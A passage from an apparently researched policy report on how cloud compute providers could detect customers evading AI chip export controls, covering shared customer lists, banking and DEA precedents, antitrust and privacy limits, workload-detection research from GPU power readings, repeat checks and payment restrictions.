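(16^3)^5 = (16^5)^3 = 16^15

A also learns that B has one other customer, but not that it is Dogwood. B learns only that A has three customers, unless A shares the result. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, so real systems use numbers so large that this would take far too long.

The method finds only exact matches. "Cedar Ltd" and "Cedar Limited" would become unrelated numbers, so providers would do better to compare company registration numbers. But if a customer rents as Cedar from one provider and through a front company, Elm, from the other, the registration numbers wouldn't match either. The providers could also compare bank accounts, telephone numbers or owners' passport numbers, which would catch an evader who reused one of them, but the method can't find a link that neither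 provider has recorded.

A dishonest provider could also add companies it wants as customers to its own list, to find out whether a competitor serves them. Auditing the lists and limiting queries would make this harder. More elaborate versions can add up the chips that a shared customer rents from different providers and reveal only whether the total is above a threshold. In principle, these could replace the central body without any provider handing over its customer list, though they need more computation and have the same problem with names.

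### What banks have achieved

US banks have been able to ask each other about suspicious customers since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Section 314(b) of the act protects them from liability when they share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity, according to *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Participation is voluntary, and institutions have to register. Typically, an investigator at one bank contacts a counterpart at another about a particular customer.

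More than 7,000 institutions were taking part in 314(b) sharing at the end of 2020, according to FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting*. Only 1,523 of them filed suspicious activity reports that mentioned the sharing that year. There were 17,384 such reports, up from 14,997 in 2018, and 2,417 of the 2020 reports concerned structuring. US institutions filed roughly 2.5 million suspicious activity reports in total in 2020, so fewer than 1% mentioned the sharing. Because these figures only count reports, they are little help in estimating how many criminals the sharing stopped.

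Use of the system still seems patchy. Verafin's *FinCEN's Updated 314(b) Guidance* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 23% of institutions had not enrolled and fewer than one in five shared information regularly. Verafin sells compliance software, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but FinCEN's own figures also suggest patchy use.

Legal uncertainty is part of the reason. In 2005, industry officials told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that they were unsure how much they could share. In June 2026, the US Department of the Treasury announced guidance confirming that banks may share information about suspected fraud, including IP addresses and accounts with similar identifying details. But a former official of a US bank regulator warned in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no court had tested the legal protection. If banks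 still hesitate after 25 years of statutory protection, compute providers, which have none, will probably share very little voluntarily.

Singapore's COSMIC platform is a closer match to the problem of front companies. Six large banks have used this database since April 2024 to share warnings about customers. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), it covers three risks, including the misuse of companies, and banks share information only about customers whose warning signs reach set thresholds. The thresholds rise with the seriousness of the step, from asking another bank about a customer, to volunteering information, to putting the customer on the shared watchlist.

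*S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) reports that in COSMIC's first year, sharing led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and detect two suspicious networks. This is the most encouraging result from any of the bank systems, although it doesn't show how many of the closed accounts belonged to criminals. The Financial Action Task Force recommended expanding the platform, but found gaps in how Singapore verifies beneficial owners, which sharing among banks can't fix. *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*, from Singapore Law Watch, quotes a Singapore lawyer who doubted that COSMIC would help much when money crosses borders. A purely national system for compute would have the same weakness, because an evader can rent chips abroad just as easily.

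Five Dutch banks went further by setting up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns across their payments that no single bank could spot. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. In the pilot they pooled a year's transactions, and the plan allowed compliance officers to exchange the names of companies they suspected, as ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reported. It is hard to tell from public sources how many cases TMNL found that the banks would have missed.

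The banks decided in 2024 to wind TMNL down because they considered its model incompatible with the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* explains that the law allows joint investigations only under strict conditions and that TMNL's way of working lacked a legal basis. The Dutch office that receives banks' reports thought the decision "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). It may have been right, since Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) suggests that the new EU rules leave more room for some forms of sharing.

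TMNL pooled payment data from customers whom nobody suspected, whereas COSMIC starts with customers that banks already have concerns about. A central body that received every compute customer's usage data would be closer to TMNL. It would need a clear legal basis from the start, though it could limit the intrusion by collecting totals only for large customers.

### Counting a buyer's other suppliers

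American drug distributors had much the same problem as compute providers. A pharmacy that wanted suspicious quantities of opioids could buy from several distributors, each of which saw only its own sales. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which licenses the distributors, already collected sales reports from all of them. In February 2018 it introduced an online tool that shows a distributor how many others have sold a particular drug to a prospective buyer over six months. Later that year Congress required the agency to share quantities as well, and since 2019 the tool has shown how much each supplier sold, without naming the suppliers.

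A compute regulator could copy this approach fairly directly. Before renting 600 H100s to a customer, a provider would look the customer up and see that it already rents 2,400 chips from four other providers. The provider would not learn its competitors' names or prices, and nobody would have accused the customer of anything.

The drug system has two advantages that compute lacks. Distributors must report their sales by law, and every pharmacy needs a DEA registration, so one buyer can't easily pose as five. Companies need no comparable license to rent chips. Speed also matters more for compute, because a regulator that published figures some months late would miss a 90-day training run. There also seems to be no public evaluation of how much diversion the DEA's tool has prevented. The tool's effect would be hard to isolate because distributors faced thousands of lawsuits over the same period.

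Those lawsuits led to one of the few public figures for the cost of such a system. In a settlement that took effect in 2022, the three largest distributors agreed to fund an independent clearinghouse that would combine their data. Together they would contribute $7.5 million a year for the first two years and $3 million a year for the next eight, or $39 million in all, plus any additional costs. The bank systems don't appear to publish comparable figures. FinCEN's whole budget was $229 million for 2024, according to Egan and Heim, but it pays for far more than information sharing. A few million dollars a year would be trivial for the large cloud companies, so cost alone is a poor reason not to build a clearinghouse for compute.

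### Competition law and privacy

The main danger of sharing usage totals is that providers could use them, like other detailed sales figures, to coordinate prices or divide up customers. Sharing a list of refused customers could lead providers to agree to refuse the same ones, which a court may treat as an illegal boycott.

Compute providers have a good precedent for sharing warnings in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Building contractors could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some reserved the full amount from each of several manufacturers and took the surplus when prices rose. The manufacturers exchanged records of these contracts to find the duplicates, but did not agree on how to treat the customers involved. The Supreme Court held that they could lawfully share information to protect themselves from fraud. Compute providers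 would have a weaker legal case for sharing information about a customer that hides its total usage but pays every bill, because the provider itself loses nothing.

In a joint statement of April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and quite different from prices, output or business plans. That reasoning applies well to a warning about a hacker's IP addresses, and perhaps to one about forged documents. It applies much less well to usage totals, which are close to sales figures.

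Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber-threat information in 2015, but it is unclear whether a company that rents chips through a front counts as a cyber threat. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what compute providers may share, but it does not seem to have published any specific to them.

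A legal duty to report to an agency, like the one for drug distributors, would remove most of the antitrust problem. In the meantime, providers can reduce the antitrust risk by keeping prices out of the warning system, having a neutral organization run it, and each deciding separately whom to serve.

The privacy objection is partly about security. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that hackers might target cloud providers to steal customers' identity documents. It also doubted that the information would do much against cyberattacks. Providers can address the security concern by sharing only a company number and the reason for the warning, rather than the documents.

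Confidentiality is harder to deal with. The working group's list of good practices, which Kelly and Saade published, includes terms of service that allow a provider to share account details with other providers after abuse. US communications law generally lets a cloud provider give account records, but not the contents of files, to another company. It restricts voluntary disclosure to the government, which is a practical reason to keep agencies out of a voluntary consortium. European law protects personal data more strictly, and this matters even when the customer is a company, because its beneficial owners are people.

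### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose the providers have 100,000 customers in total, of whom 20 are evaders. Suppose also that their screening performs very well, flagging 90% of evaders and only 1% of honest customers.

true flags = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false flags = 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are correct = 18 ÷ 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

Only about one flagged customer in 57 is an evader. Detecting all 20 evaders would barely change this proportion. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the screening could wrongly flag at most about one honest customer in 5,500.

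Mistakes do more harm when providers share warnings. A start-up that one provider wrongly refuses can go to another, but if all providers act on the same list, it may not be able to rent chips anywhere. Singapore's central bank is weighing this risk as it plans to expand COSMIC, according to Fintech News Singapore. An interviewee told The Edge Singapore that a bank there should not drop a customer solely because of shared information, even if the customer is on the watchlist. Compute providers would need the same rule.

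Providers can also limit sharing to flags about large customers. If 500 customers rent enough chips to matter and all 20 evaders are among them, the same screening produces 18 true flags and about 5 false ones. But the cutoff has to be well below the threshold for a full check, or providers will miss customers who split their usage.

Waiting for a second provider's flag would work even better if the providers' errors were unrelated. If all customers used two providers, about 16 evaders and 10 honest customers would then collect two flags. But two providers are likely to be suspicious of the same things, such as a new company with foreign owners and no website. One provider may also flag a customer because it has read the other's flag, which the other may then take as confirmation. Each entry should therefore record where the evidence came from, so that nobody counts it twice.

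Reviewing the flags is affordable. At four hours each, 1,018 flags would take about 4,100 hours, or roughly two employees working for a year. The greater harm is to honest customers who wait for a decision or never find out why a provider refused them. In US banking, the law that protects institutions when they share information also protects them when they don't tell the people concerned, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. This avoids alerting criminals, but people can't correct an entry they don't know about.

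US credit-reporting law takes the opposite approach. Consumers can see their files and dispute errors, and the credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Compute providers could adopt something in between. When shared information contributes to a refusal, the provider would tell the customer so and let them send evidence to an independent reviewer who can see the reason for the entry. Entries would expire after a year unless a provider added new evidence. An evader would learn that someone had shared a warning, but would probably have suspected that from the refusal anyway.

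## Checking customers again after sign-up

A sign-up check goes out of date when a customer's owners, needs or users change. "Continuous verification" is a loose name for three ways of noticing such changes. A provider can repeat the identity check on a schedule, repeat it after certain events, or monitor how the customer uses the chips for signs that its stated purpose is false.

Scheduled reviews are easy to audit, because a regulator only has to count the overdue ones, but they are slow to catch changes. With yearly reviews, a provider notices a change of owner six months late on average, and a 90-day training run can start and finish between two reviews. Re-checking customers when a relevant event occurs is faster, but only if the provider hears about the event. Usage monitoring doesn't depend on what the customer discloses, but it can only raise a suspicion and can't identify who is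 behind the account.

### Events that should prompt a new check

| Event | What the provider checks | Common innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| New owner, director or parent company | Ownership, against the current lists | An investment round |
| Demand far beyond the stated project | Purpose, funding and linked accounts | A product that sells well |
| New source of payment | Who is paying, and why | A change of bank |
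| Large order from a dormant account | Whether the same people still run the company | A project that has restarted |
| Logins from an unexpected country | Confirmation from a known contact | Travel or remote staff |
| Usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose | An explanation, perhaps with technical evidence | A change of plan |
| New names on a sanctions or export list | All existing customers' names | The customer has done nothing |

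Egan and Heim propose watching for usage that grows beyond the stated project, or that looks like training when the customer said it would only run a finished model. They also count connections from a country of concern, or large data flows to and from one, as risk factors. Banks routinely check customers' names again when a screening list changes.

Most of these events are usually harmless, so the provider's response should depend on the size of the order. A customer that goes from 2 chips to 20 has grown tenfold but is still too small to matter. A dormant account that comes back with a new payer and asks for 600 chips should get a full check before it receives any.

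### Alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold

The alerts in Egan and Heim's scheme are meant to let the provider finish the full check before a customer reaches the threshold and loses access. How much time they give the provider depends on how many chips the customer has. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations and the provider counts H100s at their peak speed:

| Chips rented | 50% alert | 80% alert | Threshold reached | Time left after the 80% alert |
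|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Day 39 | Day 62 | Day 78 | 16 days |
| 30,000 | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 8 | 37 hours |

Thirty-seven hours is too short to trace owners through several countries. An alert set by date would work better, for example 30 days before the customer will reach the threshold at its current rate. For the customer with 30,000 chips, that means checking before the job starts. Egan and Heim largely expect this already, since an order of that size goes through a sales team. The percentages therefore matter mainly for customers who add chips over time.

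Terminating a customer at the threshold also has limited effect, because the customer keeps everything it has computed so far and can carry on with another provider. The customer would get less computing done if the provider refused additional chips from the 50% alert onwards and paused the job at 80% if the customer still hadn't answered. A short pause is annoying for honest customers but rarely disastrous, because training software regularly saves its progress.

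Egan and Heim expect hardly any customers to be near the threshold, but this depends on setting it so high that very few developers can afford to reach it. Renting the roughly 760 H100s needed to reach the November 2026 rule's threshold costs about $1.4 million a month, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Many more companies can afford that, and some will be close to the threshold for ordinary business reasons.

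The running total also includes experiments and failed attempts, and according to Egan and Heim it can be two to four times the compute of the training itself. A developer whose final model needs only 40% of the threshold may therefore cross it. This creates extra work with honest customers but also makes a hidden project easier to notice.

### Telling training from other work

Billing records are a poor test of a customer's stated purpose, because a reserved chip usually costs the same whether the customer uses it to train a model, to answer users' questions or not at all. Several studies in 2026 looked at the chip's power draw instead.

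A chip running a finished model passes data through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then an update of the model's parameters. This cycle repeats thousands of times, producing a regular pattern in the chip's electricity use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier that was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of other runs for training. They then disguised training in 20 ways, each time testing the classifier on a kind of disguise it had not seen. Accuracy averaged 92%, but ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises.

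These readings are suitable for monitoring customers as long as the provider controls the software that collects them. Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own operating system, so the customer may control that software instead. A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier had not seen.

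They also tested four disguises, each against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise mixed small training updates into ordinary use of a model, and detection ranged from 48% to 88% until they added a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update. That raised detection to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. An evader with 600 chips would get the work of about 180 to 430, so even a detector that sometimes fails would slow evaders who disguise their training to avoid it.

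Both classifiers need examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work that an operator had declared, and treated anything different as suspicious. The method caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That sounds low, but a provider watching each of a customer's 600 chips separately would get

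600 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,600 false alarms a day

A rate based on a single alarm is very rough, and the provider could wait until many chips raised the alarm together, since a large training run keeps its chips synchronized. Still, providers should not plan to have a person check every alarm. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the method, so the provider must be confident that the customer was honest during the recording.

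The evidence comes from small setups. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in a machine. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which is encouraging, but detecting a job on 3,000 chips is different and needs its own test.

Classifying a customer's work as training or something else can expose a customer who claims to be running a chatbot while training a new model, but it doesn't help against a front company that openly says it trains models. It matters even less for the November rule, which counts computing for a restricted company toward the threshold whether the company trains a model or runs one. The exemption for commercial recommender systems does depend on the kind of work, but an operator who can tell that a customer is training a model still doesn't know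 whether the model recommends shoes or writes software.

#### When the provider cannot see the workload

Confidential computing keeps the customer's data encrypted, but the provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and how much traffic goes in and out. It can also measure electricity use with an outside probe. In principle, the provider should be able to detect training this way, because encryption doesn't remove the extra steps that training involves. The probe matters most here because the provider has so little other evidence.

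But customers who pay for confidentiality have good reason to object. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used such physical signals to recover the design and parameters of models, and that related leaks have let others reconstruct users' text. A provider could reduce the danger by recording less. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their detector worked almost as well with one reading in 256. The provider could also classify the signals inside the sensor and keep only the result. Attestation of the customer's software is another option.

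### A change of use after the chips have arrived

Export controls mostly apply when goods move, but the November rule can require a license for chips that stay where they are. This is because US export law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer.

A new contract alone can therefore make a license necessary. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the duty to get one can fall on the data center's owner or operator, or on anyone else who makes such a transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that the duty applies whether or not the holder of the chips took part in the original export. This means a company that buys an existing data center and its chips also takes on the duty.

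The rule's published explanation sets no interval for repeated checks. But an operator can't know when it needs a license unless it tracks its customers' ultimate parents and the amount of compute it supplies to restricted customers. Suppose it rents 700 H100s, or about 11.1 million TPP, to one Chinese company. If the company asks for another 100, the total would rise to 12.7 million, and the operator would need a license before supplying them. A yearly review would probably miss that, so the check has to be part of approving the order.

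The bureau had already put a similar duty on some chip buyers. License terms for certain exports to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), require the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The November rule extends the idea to data centers that were never party to such a license, and leaves their operators to work out what counts as adequate checking.

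#### A start-up with a new parent

A European start-up might rent 1,000 H100s for a year in a data center outside the United States, and be bought by a Chinese group in the fifth month. The staff, the software and the bill stay the same, but the start-up's ultimate parent now has its headquarters in a restricted country. Because 1,000 chips is above the threshold, the operator needs a license to keep supplying the start-up. The bureau's 90-day allowance for existing services doesn't apply, because it covers only services that restricted companies were already receiving before the rule.

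A contract can handle most of this. It could require the start-up to give, say, 60 days' notice before a sale closes, and let the operator suspend or shrink the service on the closing date. Cutting the rental to 750 chips would bring it just under the threshold, if the operator doesn't also have to count chips rented to other restricted companies. If the start-up hides the sale, the operator can act on the breach of contract and has a record of having asked. That record matters under a rule that depends on the operator's knowledge, but it would be a weak excuse if newspapers had reported the sale.

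Partial sales are harder to judge, because an investor with a 20% stake and the right to appoint the management may control the company without becoming its parent on paper. The rule also depends on where the parent is headquartered, so a buyer on the Entity List doesn't trigger it if the buyer is based outside the countries the rule covers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until January 10, 2027. If the suspension ends then, some customers' status could change overnight even if the companies themselves haven't changed.

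### Stolen and sold accounts

When an account is stolen, the provider and the real customer both want to stop the thief. The customer will notice the bill or the lost access, and the provider can look for unfamiliar devices, changed contact details and orders that don't fit the account's history. The provider can settle most cases by calling a phone number that was on file before the contact details changed. Theft is also a poor way to obtain several hundred chips for months, because somebody has to pay for them and the account's owner is likely to complain before the months are up.

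A sold account is much harder to detect. The registered director will answer the telephone, show a passport and confirm that all is well, so repeating the identity check achieves nothing. Providers may even make such accounts more valuable, since Kelly and Saade describe selling additional services to an existing trusted customer as low-risk. That is sensible for a hospital adding storage, but if a small web designer suddenly wants 600 H100s, years of paid bills are weak evidence that the new order is legitimate.

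The provider's best evidence is then the mismatch between the company and what it is buying. The provider can ask who will run the job, speak to the engineers and compare the price with the company's revenue. For very large orders, it could limit access to named employees with physical security keys. The seller could hand over the keys too, but would then have to stay involved until the job finished. Video checks are becoming less useful. Kelly and Saade warn that AI-generated documents, faces and voices increasingly deceive trained security staff.

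### How often banks check

US and European regulators are moving in different directions. A 2016 US rule required banks to identify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opened another account. FinCEN has already granted relief from this requirement, and on November 17, 2026, it proposed making the relief permanent, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm welcomes the change because it sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. Banks would still have to monitor their customers and update customer information when the risk warrants it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

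The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets maximum intervals instead. Banks must update their information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on all others at least every five years, and sooner if relevant circumstances change.

Both systems expect a bank to react to events, but they differ over whether it also needs a deadline for checking again when nothing seems to have happened. FinCEN's case is strong for a company opening its tenth small account. But if a customer conceals an event, the bank doesn't know it should check again, and a deadline at least limits how long the mistake lasts. US providers would also have less to check a customer's answers against, because the administration has eliminated most US beneficial ownership reporting, as Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*.

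For compute, the European one-year limit makes sense as a backstop for large customers, with trigger events prompting most repeat checks. Five years is longer than many AI companies have existed. A gap that long hardly matters for a customer with eight chips, as long as the provider checks again before the customer expands to 800.

### What the reviews would cost

Surveys by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, have put the typical cost of reviewing one corporate customer at roughly $1,500 to $3,000. That range may be too high for compute providers, because Fenergo gains if reviews look expensive and large banks have complicated customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, but this total is little help in pricing a single review because it includes software, transaction monitoring and much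 else.

Take a provider with 10,000 business customers, 100 of which rent enough chips to matter, and assume that events trigger 200 extra reviews a year:

| Policy | Reviews a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone once a year | 10,000 | $15 million to $30 million |
| Large customers yearly, others every five years | 2,080 | $3.1 million to $6.2 million |
| Large customers yearly, others only after a trigger | 300 | $450,000 to $900,000 |

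At $2.50 per chip-hour, a customer with 760 H100s pays about $16.6 million a year, so even a $3,000 review is less than 0.02% of the bill. A customer that spends $2,000 a year may cost more to review than it pays. The cost of reviewing small customers probably explains much of the industry's resistance. The providers that told Kelly and Saade they feared "potentially exorbitant compliance cost" were responding to a proposal with no compute threshold.

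The table leaves out the harm to customers. If a provider emails a hospital's finance manager about a review while the manager is on leave, an automated system could shut off the hospital's software because a form wasn't returned by the deadline. Providers could avoid most such accidents by contacting two people at each customer, freezing new orders first, and stopping running work only when a large customer refuses to answer or the law requires it.

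## Restricting anonymous and cryptocurrency payment

A customer who lies about everything else still has to pay, and how much the payment reveals depends on its type.

A name-matched payment comes from an account whose holder a bank or exchange has identified, and the provider has compared that holder's name with the customer's. A pseudonymous payment carries a lasting identifier but no name. The usual example is a transfer from a self-held cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone can create without showing identification. An anonymous payment has no name and no identifier that leads back to the payer. Prepaid cards bought with cash are nearly anonymous, as is cryptocurrency that has been through a mixer. Mixers are services that obscure the source, destination or amount of a transfer, and FinCEN (2023) describes them as intended to make transactions untraceable.

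An ordinary card payment is somewhere between pseudonymous and name-matched. The bank knows who holds the card, but the provider usually sees only the card number and whatever name the customer typed.

### What a payment adds to screening

A payment can give the provider a second check on a customer's identity, which a bank or exchange has already done and paid for. Payment details can also link customer accounts that use the same card, bank account or wallet.

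Genesis Cloud, a GPU provider, accepts only cards with 3D Secure, which has the cardholder's bank confirm the purchase. By default, it also refuses prepaid cards and any card already linked to another account. Refusing a repeated card is simple, but it alerts an evader, who can then use a different one. A provider would learn more by quietly accepting the card and adding up the usage of both accounts.

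Cryptocurrency payments are sometimes easier to link to each other than card payments, because most blockchains are public. If a customer pays five providers from one wallet, an investigator can see all five payments without asking any of the providers. In 2021 the FBI traced the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, had paid to hackers, and recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins. But new wallets are free, so investigators can only link payments this way when a customer reuses a wallet or funds several from the same source.

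### Which GPU rental services take cryptocurrency

Many smaller compute providers accept cryptocurrency. Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners of GPUs rent them out, asks for a verified email address and prepayment. It takes cards through the payment company Stripe and cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com, according to Vast.ai's *Billing*. Spheron accepts ether and two stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Hyperbolic lets customers connect a wallet and send stablecoins directly, and advertises this to AI agents as well as to people. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Hyperbolic*, tested the service and had an H100 ready in under 25 seconds, so any check on such a purchase has to be automatic. GPUFlow, a cryptocurrency-based marketplace, states that it requires no KYC.

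Larger and more conventional firms differ in which payment methods they accept. DigitalOcean lets some customers pay in stablecoins from any of more than 400 wallets but refuses prepaid cards. CUDO Compute's *What payment methods do you support?* lists only bank cards and PayPal, though customers can request other arrangements for large payments.

The US GPU cloud Runpod accepts cryptocurrency but limits how much new customers can spend. Its *Billing overview* says that cryptocurrency payments go through payment processors, and that customers must first complete any KYC check these require. New accounts can spend at most $80 an hour, enough for 32 H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour. Above $5,000, customers can pay by invoice, using a bank transfer or card, and another Runpod page also lists the exchange Coinbase as an option. Anyone can start a cluster of 16 GPUs, but 64 requires a higher spending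 limit, and the cluster documentation refers customers who want up to 512 to the sales team.

| Cluster | How the customer gets it | TPP with H100s | TPP with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GPUs | On demand | 0.25 million | 0.58 million |
| 64 GPUs | After a higher spending limit | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |
| 512 GPUs | Through the sales team | 8.1 million | 18.4 million |

Only the 512 B200s would exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 export rule, and customers have to talk to a salesperson to get them. Vast.ai also arranges clusters only on request, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that reviews GPU clouds, considers it mainly a platform for individual developers and hobbyists. Quick, lightly checked purchases therefore seem well below the scale that worries export officials, at least at a single provider.

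### What US rules ask about payment

The January 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security would have required providers to collect foreign customers' card numbers, account numbers, customer and transaction identifiers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and any other payment details. Providers would also have had to include these details in reports on foreign customers training large AI models. The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

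The draft did not require the payer's name to match the customer's, but the bureau asked for comments on whether to make providers verify payments.

Export guidance covers payment even less. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven new warning signs for chip sellers, on matters such as addresses, websites and headquarters, but none on payment. The bureau's older general list of warning signs does include a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance.

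### Four possible rules, from mild to severe

The mildest rule would make providers record the payment source, much as the 2024 proposal would have. This would cost little, because providers need most of the data for billing anyway, and it would support the aggregation rules and the re-checks after a change of payer. But the record is least informative about the people it is meant to catch, who may pay from a cryptocurrency wallet created that morning instead of with a card that leads to a name. The i2Coalition had "grave concerns" about the proposal's effect on users who value their privacy, and it is unclear what those users would get in return.

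A stricter provider would refuse any payment whose verified name differs from the customer's. This would block many honest customers, such as founders who put their company's first bills on their own cards and subsidiaries whose parent companies pay for them. The provider could accept such payers after checking them too, which is sensible for an order of 600 chips but excessive for one. Matching names is also technically awkward, because banks' name-checking services generally let a payer check the recipient's name but don't let the recipient check the payer's. A provider could instead send a few cents back to the customer's account and check the name on it.

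#### Accepting only cryptocurrency that comes with a name

A provider could also accept cryptocurrency only through regulated exchanges that pass on the sender's details. Banks have long had to do this for wire transfers under the travel rule, which the Financial Action Task Force extended to cryptocurrency in 2019. The sending exchange identifies its customer and sends the customer's name and account details with the transfer to the receiving exchange, which checks names against sanctions lists. The rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more in the United States and, since the end of 2024, to transfers of any size in the European Union.

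The threshold matters little for large rentals. Renting 600 H100s for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $3.24 million, so a customer would need more than 1,000 separate transfers to keep each one below $3,000, and that many transfers would be conspicuous.

But the data goes only as far as the receiving exchange or payment processor. The compute provider is that firm's client and may see only a credit to its account. For the rule to work, the processor would have to pass on the sender's name or at least confirm that it matches the customer's. The rule also depends on the honesty of the sending exchange, and a compute provider has no good way to judge an exchange abroad that is barely supervised. By the Task Force's count in 2025, 85 of 117 jurisdictions had passed travel-rule laws, but some of them may not enforce those laws effectively.

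In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the US threshold for keeping sender data on cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 and making clear that the rules covered cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has since withdrawn the plan. The US Treasury's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network Proposes Rule* (2020) describes another proposal, which would have required banks and money services businesses to keep records and verify customers' identities for transfers above $3,000 to or from self-held wallets, and to report those above $10,000 within 15 days. Coin Center, a group that advocates for open blockchains, objected to both the process and the substance in its *Comments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2020). The rule does not appear to have become final.

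FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the banking regulators, would require stablecoin issuers to identify their customers. This should help when a renter buys stablecoins directly from the issuer, but probably much less when the coins have passed through several self-held wallets.

#### Refusing cryptocurrency above a threshold

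The strictest rule would ban cryptocurrency payments for large rentals. The European Union has adopted a similar rule for cash, which will cap payments to businesses at €10,000 from July 2027. A compute regulator could apply the ban to rentals above, say, 64 H100s, counting linked accounts together.

I doubt, though, that such a ban would catch many customers. Under the marketplaces' own terms, large orders already go through sales staff and invoices, and someone with $3.24 million to spend can usually set up a company with a bank account. A ban would also turn away legitimate cryptocurrency businesses whose identities their exchange could have confirmed.

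### A front company and a hobbyist

A front company could pay for 600 H100s from an ordinary business bank account, while a hobbyist could pay for 8 from a self-held wallet without giving a name.

| Rule | Front company | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Record the payment source | Accepted | Accepted |
| Match the names | Accepted | Refused |
| Take cryptocurrency only from regulated exchanges | Accepted, since it pays by bank | Refused, unless an exchange identifies them |
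| Refuse cryptocurrency above 64 chips | Accepted | Accepted |

The front company passes every time because the account is in its own name. The two middle rules instead stop the hobbyist, who would need 80 years, with all 8 chips at peak speed, to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, so they are poorly targeted for controlling frontier training.

Payment restrictions look more useful against hackers, the original target of the 2024 proposal, and against people training small biological models, because both groups can use rentals small enough to pay for anonymously. Whether to restrict such rentals depends mostly on how seriously a government takes these two risks.

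The front company's bank may still detect it through its payments. The bank can see that a firm with no sales has received $3 million from abroad and sent it all to a GPU cloud, whereas the provider sees only a paid invoice. In 2023 FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security asked banks to mark reports of suspected export-control evasion with a special key term so investigators could find them. Explicitly extending that request to rented chips would cost very little and seems more promising against front companies than any of the four rules.

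### What ransomware shows about checks at exchanges

Ransomware gangs collect cryptocurrency and eventually need an exchange that will convert it to ordinary money. Their transactions are therefore a reasonable test of whether pressure on exchanges reduces illicit payment or moves it elsewhere.

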